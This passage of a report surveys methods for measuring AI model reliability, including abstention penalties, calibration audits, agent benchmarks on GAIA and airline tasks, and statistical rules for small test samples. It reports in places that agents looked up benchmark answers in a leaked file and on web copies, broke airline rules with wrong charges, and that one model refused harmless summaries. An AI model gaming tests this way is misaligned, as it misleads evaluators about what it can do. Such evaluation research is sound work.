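| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1 stated, no check | Penalty of 1 stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
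| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but one who used the penalty would adopt it for all four models.

Applying the penalty matters more to this result than telling the models about it. When the models didn't know about the penalty and it was applied afterwards, the check still improved scores, raising GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case they replaced it with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This part of the result is therefore little evidence about declining to answer.

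### Objections to the penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a good score on questions that include one doesn't show what a model will do when a customer simply asks about a late fee. A deployer can put the threshold in the model's instructions, but this may not be enough. All four models declined more often as the penalty rose, yet without the check they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than declining every question. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and the models might be better at telling when to decline billing questions. Still, the company shouldn't assume that telling its assistant to answer only when 95% sure will keep errors below 5%.

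Training models to follow a stated threshold is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a fixed penalty teaches a model only one level of caution. Wu and colleagues had earlier put the threshold in the prompt, but they reported that this did not produce distinct behaviour at different thresholds.

Another objection is that a penalty could make models decline too often. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training models that answer from retrieved documents, tries to prevent this by considering how often the model is right when it attempts the same question. The model would then get less reward for declining questions it can usually answer.

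Many answers also don't fit the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". A long reply may contain nine true statements and one false one, and withholding the whole reply would lose the true ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes showing the full reply with the uncertain claims highlighted. This would suit a clinician reading a report, but training a model to do it is harder because the training data lack labels for whether individual claims are correct.

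Benchmarks may not be the main cause of the problem either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that they reward guessing, but also blames the human ratings that developers use in training, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't change those ratings. Kalai and colleagues show that an incentive to guess exists, but they don't measure how much of the guessing it causes. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, so a developer can evidently release a cautious model despite the incentive. The case for scoring models with the penalty is stronger, since it doesn't depend on why they guess. A deployer can apply the penalty to its own test results today, setting its size by how much harm a wrong answer would do.

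### A model with 99% confidence in almost everything

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audited the model that Apple lets outside developers build into apps and found that its stated confidence was useless. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, typically with no company server to check its answers.

One small model's average stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8%. Its calibration error was 70 percentage points, and about 68% of its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Three other small models made fewer of these confident errors, but their AUROC values were only 0.47 to 0.52, also close to chance.

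Refusals were not a dependable signal either. The Apple model gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions based on a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. It also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, while the other three models refused none of them. The summaries it did produce were more faithful to the source texts than the other models' summaries.

Pandey and colleagues also trained software to tell right answers from wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability and hedging. On about 3,000 confident answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.55. Their margin of error excludes 0.5, the score expected by chance, so there was a faint signal, but it was too weak to use. They describe the result as indistinguishable from chance.

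Agreement across five samples worked much better:

| Signal | AUROC, factual questions | AUROC, maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the answer | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Pandey and colleagues used this signal to have the system decline questions on which its samples disagreed too much. It then answered only 28% of the factual questions, but its accuracy on those was 83%, compared with 43% when it answered all of them. Across the 103 questions, wrong answers fell from 59 to about five, but correct answers also fell from 44 to about 24. Because the 83% is based on only 29 answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 92%.

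The reported share of confident answers to false-premise questions also fell from 75% to 3%. This drop is limited evidence of improvement, because the right response to every question in that test was to decline or challenge the premise, so a system that never answered anything would have scored perfectly.

The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so any app developer could use it. But the model has to generate five times as much text, which drains the battery and may slow the answer. Pandey and colleagues suggest reserving the method for questions where a mistake would be serious. Their audit covered one small model, and they did not record the operating system version, so the figures may not hold after an update.

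How well a model's stated confidence is calibrated varies with the task and the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that five small models overstated their confidence by 60 to 78 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, while their token probabilities were too high by much less. On easier tasks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, or better. Rabanser and colleagues also report better calibration in recent frontier models. A deployer should therefore compare the two signals on its own hardest questions, where confident mistakes are most likely.

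### Predicting failure from the question

People judge an answer both by the confidence that comes with it and by what they expect the model to be good at. Pandey and colleagues tested software rather than people, so their audit can't show how well users would spot errors.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's expectations of how it will do on others. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People tend to assume that someone who can solve a hard problem can solve an easier one on the same subject, which isn't always true of a language model. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the study gives a deployer good reason to test how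 well its staff can predict which questions an assistant will get right before relying on their judgement.

Software can also predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 scales for demands such as knowledge or reasoning, then used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 models would succeed on individual questions. These predictions were better than those of software trained on the text of the questions, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

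A much simpler place for a deployer to start is ranking conversations by the kind of dispute, without querying the model. In the earlier made-up profile of billing disputes, this ranking alone gives an AUROC of about 0.71. The assistant fails most often on disputes about closed accounts, and sending only those to staff would remove 5% of its conversations and about a quarter of its serious failures.

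## Whether reliability rises with capability

A deployer whose assistant makes too many mistakes might decide to wait for a more capable model. Developers encourage this, as when Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 as a model that handles long, complex tasks "with rigor and consistency". If more capable models are automatically more reliable, there is little reason to measure reliability separately.

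Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and concluded that two years of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their figures show a closer link between accuracy and reliability than this conclusion suggests, although the link is much weaker for some parts of reliability than for others.

### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

The study first appeared in February 2026 and covered 14 models, as the team explained in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. The version revised for the machine learning conference ICML covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

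Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The other is the airline part of *τ-bench*, in which an agent changes bookings and pays refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. An agent succeeds on a task if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

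In the paper, the agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions, then again under changed ones. In one test, GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried customer, with typing errors and abbreviations. In another, tool calls failed with a probability of 0.2. In a third, the tools' field names or formats changed, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

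Twelve measures summarise the results, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. Four cover consistency (in outcomes, types of action, order of actions and use of resources), three cover robustness (to tool faults, changed formats and rewording), and three cover predictability (calibration, discrimination and the Brier score). The overall reliability score averages these three dimensions. It leaves out the last two measures, which cover how often an agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are, so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare disasters.

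### Results by dimension

On the study's dashboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate model averages 16.7% accuracy over the two benchmarks and has an overall reliability score of 0.69. The most accurate model averages 80.0% and has a reliability score of 0.85. The newest model on the dashboard dates from May 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

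This table gives figures for the airline tasks from Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
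| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Progress on GAIA was slower. The dashboard's summary describes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as no more reliable there than their predecessors. However, GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 on GAIA, above the 0.72 of GPT-5.2 in its standard setting. The summary may be comparing GPT-5.5 with a version of GPT-5.2 that used more reasoning, which the researchers also tested. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in the structured airline tasks than on the open web, where an agent can go wrong in more ways.

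Consistency stayed low, especially on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the types of action and 0.53 for their order. It scored 0.61 for resource use, which on the study's scale means the standard deviation between runs was about half the average. Variation that large would make it hard for a company to budget.

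On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools had faults, but they kept between 66% and 100% when the tasks were reworded. Even the model with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% after rewording, falling from 68.5% accuracy to about 53%.

Calibration improved greatly, while discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard results for GAIA, the most accurate model (79.2%) has the lowest discrimination, at 0.57, while the least accurate model scores 0.73. Staff who checked only the most accurate model's least confident answers would be little better at finding errors than if they picked answers at random.

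Recent models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On the dashboard, GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 for these tasks corresponds to an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. This fits poorly with Rabanser and colleagues' description of most violations as low to moderate in severity, though the average is rough because it comes from only a few violations.

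### How many tasks succeed every time

In the table, outcome consistency rises only from 0.76 to 0.83, because a task that an agent fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. The number of tasks that an agent completes every time changes far more.

The dashboard doesn't state that number for these models, but it follows from the published scores. They fit three runs of each airline task, not the five that the paper describes. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs, a task has an outcome consistency of 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they don't. The average score therefore reveals how many tasks had mixed results, and the remaining successes must come from tasks that succeeded all three times:

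| Model | Successful runs, out of 78 | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks completed in all three runs, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 5 | 18 or 19 |

An airline would consider this a large improvement in reliability. Pass^3, the probability of three successes in a row, rises from at most 12% for Claude 3 Haiku to at least 69% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is still inconsistent on about a fifth of the tasks, only slightly fewer than Claude 3 Haiku, but most of the consistent failures have become consistent successes.

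How small the gain in the overall score seems also depends on how one reads the scale. From the least to the most accurate model on the dashboard, the share of failed tasks falls by about three-quarters, and the distance from a perfect reliability score falls by about half. The 15 models rank in a similar order by accuracy and by reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical orders), or 0.71 on GAIA alone. Two models on GAIA have the same reliability score, 0.82, despite accuracies of 25.7% and 76.2%, so a deployer can't choose between models by this score alone.

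### How accuracy affects the reliability scores

Some of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues designed to be independent of accuracy still depend on it. The overall score uses the Brier score for predictability. A model that always reported 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise as it solved more tasks. On the airline tasks, predictability rises from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for GPT-5.5, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference between the two models' overall scores. Discrimination also improves, so some of the increase reflects confidence scores that better separate successes from failures, but a good part may just reflect higher accuracy.

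Accuracy affects outcome consistency too. If a model's average accuracy is A, its outcome consistency can't be lower than

(2A − 1)².

For the least accurate model on GAIA, which solves 12.9% of the tasks, this minimum is 0.55. For GPT-5.5, which solves 62.8% according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, it is 0.07. The weaker model's consistency of 0.84 is therefore less impressive than it looks next to GPT-5.5's 0.60. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task. The higher minimum for models that fail most tasks could also explain part of this pattern.

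A fairer comparison measures how far a model has moved from its minimum towards 1. If C is its outcome consistency, the adjusted score is

(C − (2A − 1)²) / (1 − (2A − 1)²).

On GAIA, the adjusted scores range from 0.76 to 0.81 for the four most accurate models and from 0.60 to 0.76 for the five least accurate. Consistency seems to rise somewhat with capability, but GPT-5.5 is a clear exception. It is the fifth most accurate of the 15 models, but its adjusted score of 0.57 is the third lowest.

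An error in the formula made consistency look considerably worse in the first version of the study. Any task without a unanimous result scored 0, so four successes in five runs scored the same as an even split. The corrected formula gives four successes in five runs a score of 0.36. In an earlier copy of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard results for the airline tasks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. The team corrected the error after four readers independently reported it, but kept the conclusion that consistency is low.

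The robustness measures divide accuracy after a change by accuracy before it and are capped at 1, so they don't show improvements. Claude 3 Haiku scores 1.00 for tool faults and rewording on the airline tasks because it did no worse than its usual accuracy of 20.5%. Accuracy after each change is more useful to a deployer because it shows how many tasks still succeed.

### Mild faults and unchecked rewordings

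The high scores for tool faults may say more about the test than about the agents. According to the code printed in the paper's appendix, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. An agent that makes ten calls has about a one in five chance of seeing any fault at all. A company whose booking system is sometimes down for an hour can't assume that an agent with a score of 1.00 will cope. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

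The rewording test, by contrast, may exaggerate some losses. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning, but they describe only automatic checks, which removed formatting debris and very short texts. Their examples show why someone should have read the rewordings. One rewording of a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower names Paris, which makes the question easier. Another, from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, changes "3 checked bags" to "a few bags with me" and gives the total as three. An agent could reasonably take those for hand luggage and make a different booking.

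### Effects of the surrounding software and settings

Each benchmark used a single scaffold, so the results describe a model working inside one piece of software. The dashboard lists several faults that the team found in the GAIA scaffold and fixed for the final version. For example, a missing software component made agents fail every task with an Excel file. This made the models look less accurate but more consistent, because a task that always fails counts as consistent.

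Agents could also open a file that contained the correct answers, and they often went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. Looking up answers makes an agent seem more accurate and more consistent than it would be on a company's own questions. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites.

The temperature settings complicate comparisons between models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. They say this may overestimate the reliability of agents that need some randomness to perform best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ran at their developers' default settings. They were more reliable on average, even though any randomness in those defaults would have counted against them.

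The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement of whether an agent broke a rule. A judge's verdicts can change a lot with the wording of its instructions, so the difference between 94% and 95% of runs without a violation is too small to be meaningful. The improvement from 36% is much too large to dismiss for that reason, but people should still check a sample of the verdicts.

### Confident errors in earlier models

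Before this study, the best-known evidence against relying on capability alone was *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024). It found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more accurate but made more convincing mistakes. The models also made mistakes on questions that people found easy, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

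Newer models can be more cautious, as GPT-5-mini was in the test by Kalai and colleagues. But o4-mini, from the same developer, hardly ever declined the same questions, so caution depends on how a model is trained as well as how capable it is. Calibration has also improved, but the GAIA results suggest that the more serious problem remains, because a model whose average confidence is about right may still give little indication of which answers are wrong.

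### Half the time and four times in five

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens this model's time horizon by a factor of at least five.

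Most deployers need far more than 80%. METR fits its data with a curve on which the probability of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If t is the length of the task and h the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

With h at 16 hours, the two published figures imply that b is about 0.84. On this curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. If the 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours and the 80% figure is right, the 99% horizon would be shorter than four minutes.

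These extrapolations are only illustrations. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort any estimate near 99%. The horizons also don't distinguish a model that always completes the same 80% of tasks from one that completes every task 80% of the time. They do show how a model can be impressive on long tasks and still fall short of what a company needs on short ones. But a model with longer horizons at both levels will succeed more often on jobs of any given length, so in this sense reliability does rise with capability.

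### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because models that are capable enough will be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it always claimed certainty. They compare this to fairness, where a classifier that never makes a mistake can't make more mistakes about one group of people than another.

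They accept the argument for a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Two imperfect models can have the same accuracy and still differ in how predictably they fail, as models A and B did. A model can also do well on a benchmark and then do much worse after a small change to the input.

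The objection becomes relevant well before accuracy reaches 100%. By the earlier formula, a model with 95% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, and one with 99% accuracy at least 0.96. At 99%, the chance of succeeding five times in a row, averaged over the tasks, is at least 95%. Harder benchmarks don't change this for a deployer, because they don't make customers' questions about late fees any harder. On a narrow job, a model may be accurate enough that consistency needs little separate attention.

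A separate robustness test could become redundant too, but only if the accuracy figure comes from a random sample of real messages, including their typing errors. If the billing company measures 99% accuracy on tidy questions that its engineers wrote, it still needs to find out how the model handles questions that customers write.

Discrimination and the severity of failures still matter at any accuracy below 100%. If each success saves $5 and each failure costs $500, as before, a billing assistant with 99% accuracy loses the company $500 over 10,000 conversations. If a confidence signal picked out the 100 failures for staff to handle, the same assistant would save $49,500 without being any more capable.

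## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A company has to estimate from test conversations how often its assistant will fail in future ones. If the assistant made one serious mistake in 100 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be well above 1%. An assistant that fails in 4% of conversations has about a 9% chance of failing at most once in a test of 100.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

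*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The same average score can estimate both, but the uncertainty differs, because only the uncertainty about generalized accuracy includes the effect of which questions happened to get into the benchmark.

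Let n be the number of questions and K the number of times the model answers each. Let W be the average variance between runs of the same question, and V the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. The variance of the score is then

W/(nK) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, and

W/(nK) + V/n as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

Models A and B from earlier both score 90% on 100 questions. Model A always fails the same ten, so W is 0 and V is 0.09. Model B has a one in ten chance of failing any question, so W is 0.09 and V is 0. Their margins of error at 95% confidence, in percentage points, are:

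| | One run of each question | Ten runs of each question |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, benchmark accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, generalized accuracy | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Model B, benchmark accuracy | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Model B, generalized accuracy | 5.9 | 1.9 |

Extra runs make model B's score more precise, but model A's score becomes more precise only with more questions. After a single run, the evaluator can't tell which kind of model she has, so she should allow for an error of 5.9 points either way.

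Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating these margins on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and a shortened multilingual version of MMLU. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that the usual method, dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives valid margins for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who sees such a result knows which model did better on those questions, but not which would do better on a new set.

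The paper recommends generalized linear mixed models, a standard technique in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the log-odds that language model j answers question i correctly are

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ − bᵢ,

where aⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty, which the analyst assumes follows a regular distribution. On GPQA Diamond, this gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to plain averages, with narrower margins. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and if these are wrong the margins may be too narrow.

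The method also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, results varied more between questions, while on the fallacy task they varied more between runs of the same question. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore lean towards new questions for the penguin task and repeated runs for the fallacy task.

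A deployer usually wants generalized accuracy, since its customers will ask new questions. But for GPQA Diamond, "similar questions" means other hard science questions of the kind its writers produce, so even an estimate with a narrow margin of error doesn't measure how well a model handles the billing company's disputes about late fees. The company can apply the same statistics to a random sample of its own disputes to estimate accuracy on the wider population it cares about.

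### Error bars on small tests

Such a sample will often be small, because someone has to mark it. The usual 95% interval for a failure rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If the assistant makes no mistakes, the interval has no width at all, as if the test had proved the assistant perfect.

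They simulated tests of models with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data, also did badly. Two methods worked well at every test size they tried: the Wilson interval, in use since 1927, and a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Both take a line or two of code.

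| Serious failures in 100 conversations | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

The drop from 95% to 92.5% understates the problem for deployers, because the simulation averages over all levels of accuracy and deployers mostly test systems that seldom fail. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 conversations will find no failures 37% of the time, and in those cases the usual interval will wrongly exclude the true rate.

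Bowyer and colleagues advise against a third method, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, because it tends to be wider than necessary. That is a fair criticism when comparing models. But a company deciding whether to accept a system may prefer an interval that guarantees at least 95% coverage, even if it has to test a little more. The next rule is the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson method for a test with no failures.

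### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is p and the company tests it on n independent conversations drawn from its operational profile. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is no more than 5%, a perfect result supports a failure rate below p with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

For the 2.5% limit in the billing claim, 0.975¹¹⁸ is slightly more than 0.05 and 0.975¹¹⁹ slightly less, so the company needs 119 conversations without a serious failure. Stricter limits need many more:

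| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The 1% limit was the break-even failure rate for an unattended assistant whose failures cost $500 each. The 0.25% limit also included customers' losses. A team can mark 119 conversations in a few days, but marking 30,000 is a large project.

A single failure is enough to sink the smallest of these tests. With one failure in 119 conversations the observed rate is only 0.8%, yet the upper bound rises from 2.5% to 3.9%. To allow for one failure, the company has to include the chance of seeing exactly one:

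(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 2.5%, this requires 188 conversations. The extra work may be worthwhile, because the shortest test rejects most good systems. The last column shows how often an assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, comfortably inside the limit, would pass:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for the 2.5% limit | Chance that a 1% assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
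| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |
| 3 | 308 | 63% |

An assistant whose failure rate is closer to the limit needs a test with many more conversations. In Zhao's example, the estimated failure rate was 1.8% and the upper bound was 2.9%. If the conversations were independent, 13 failures in about 710 would give those figures. At the same observed rate, the company would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

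The company has to choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it plans for 119 conversations but extends the test to 188 whenever it sees one failure, an assistant that fails 2.5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of 5%. A further extension to 250 raises the chance to about 9%. Testing many versions creates an even greater risk. If engineers write 20 sets of instructions that all fail 2.5% of the time and give each the 119-conversation test, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. As when choosing a confidence threshold, they should test the version they choose on a fresh sample.

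Repairing a fault also restarts the count. If the assistant fails in its 90th conversation and an engineer rewrites its instructions, the first 89 successes came from a different version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. The earlier results may still be informative if the change was small, but the rule doesn't count them.

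Finally, the rule assumes that the oracle never misses a failure. If a model judge catches only 80% of serious failures, a clean result has to rule out a flagged rate of 2% instead of 2.5%, which takes 149 conversations. The judge's false alarms would also make a clean result very unlikely, so people would have to check every conversation it flagged.

### Results that depend on each other

The rule also assumes that results are independent, which can easily be false. Once the assistant has misread a customer's account, its later replies in the same conversation are likely to be wrong too. The correlation ρ between results in the same group (here, a conversation) measures this tendency. If 1% of replies fail overall and ρ is 0.2, then after one failure any other reply in that conversation has about a 21% chance of failing.

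When n results come in groups of m, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give an equally precise average. For 2,000 replies in conversations of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 between replies in the same conversation, it is 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 417. If none of the replies failed, a company that treated them as independent would claim a failure rate below 0.15% per reply. With an effective sample size of 417, it could claim only that the rate is below about 0.7%.

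For the billing claim, even 417 overstates the amount of testing, because the claim is about conversations and the company has tested only 100. Even if all 100 go well, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%, above the 2.5% limit. The conversations also may not be independent. If 30 of them concern the same faulty tariff document, they are closer to one test than to 30. Zhao therefore advises recording which customers, incidents and retrieved documents the conversations share.

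*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much less reliable a score can be when many test problems come from the same template. It used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates and generates many variants of each with different details. Qiu had a small maths model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100. The score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The usual 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

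The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems from ten templates give only about as much precision as 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random.

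The formula predicted that drawing GSM-Symbolic problems from ten templates would raise the standard deviation by a factor of 2.77, but on held-out problems it rose by a factor of 3.52. Qiu traced the difference to the baseline, which used so many of the available templates that it varied less than the formula assumes. A version of the formula that accounted for this predicted a factor of 3.49.

A company can't reliably estimate the correlation from a test with very few groups. Qiu tried resampling whole groups, a common correction for dependence, but when all of a test's tasks came from one coding project, the resulting intervals never contained the true score. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the standard correction for grouped questions fails on small tests, though a Bayesian model of the groups worked. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results and widened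 the usual interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated maths tests. The billing company could estimate its own correlation from a pilot with many small groups, such as two or three disputes from each of 100 incidents.

Repeated runs of one task are also a group. Suppose 70% of the variance in an assistant's results lies between questions and 30% between runs of the same question, so ρ is 0.7. Running 100 questions 20 times each gives 2,000 results but an effective sample size of only 140, and no number of repeats can raise it above about 143 (100/0.7). Running about 40 new questions once each would add as much to the effective sample size as the 1,900 repeats, with 2% of the computing. Repeats are still the right way to find out whether the assistant occasionally fails a particular question, as with the safety prompts that Broadwater ran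 up to 100 times. For a claim about all of a company's disputes, the money is usually better spent on new disputes, unless writing and marking them costs far more than running them.

### Testing hard cases more often

The earlier remedy for rare disputes, collecting extra cases and then weighting the results by actual use, is called importance sampling. Each result gets a weight,

w = (share of the case in actual use) / (share of the case in the test),

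and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose bereavement disputes, which concern a dead customer's account, make up 1% of conversations. The company tests 1,000 of these and 1,000 ordinary disputes, and finds 50 serious failures among the first and none among the second. The raw failure rate is 2.5%. Because bereavement disputes are 1% of conversations but half of the test, each failure in one has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The corrected estimate is therefore 50 × 0.02/2,000, or 0.05%. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 bereavement disputes and, on average, one failure. If the true failure rate in ordinary disputes is zero, importance sampling makes the standard error about seven times smaller than it would be with that random sample.

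A thousand successes on ordinary disputes show only that their failure rate is probably below 0.3%, though, not that it is zero. Because ordinary disputes make up 99% of use, the overall rate could be around 0.35%, seven times the estimate. A random sample of 2,000 with one failure would lower the upper bound to about 0.24%. In the company's sample, a single failure among the ordinary disputes would have a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 failures in bereavement cases, and would triple the estimate. Oversampling hard cases measures a known weakness efficiently but does little to rule out others.

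Researchers also apply importance sampling to a model's answers. They sample from an altered model that fails more often, and weight each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that, for most of the harmful requests it tested, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 samples from the original model.

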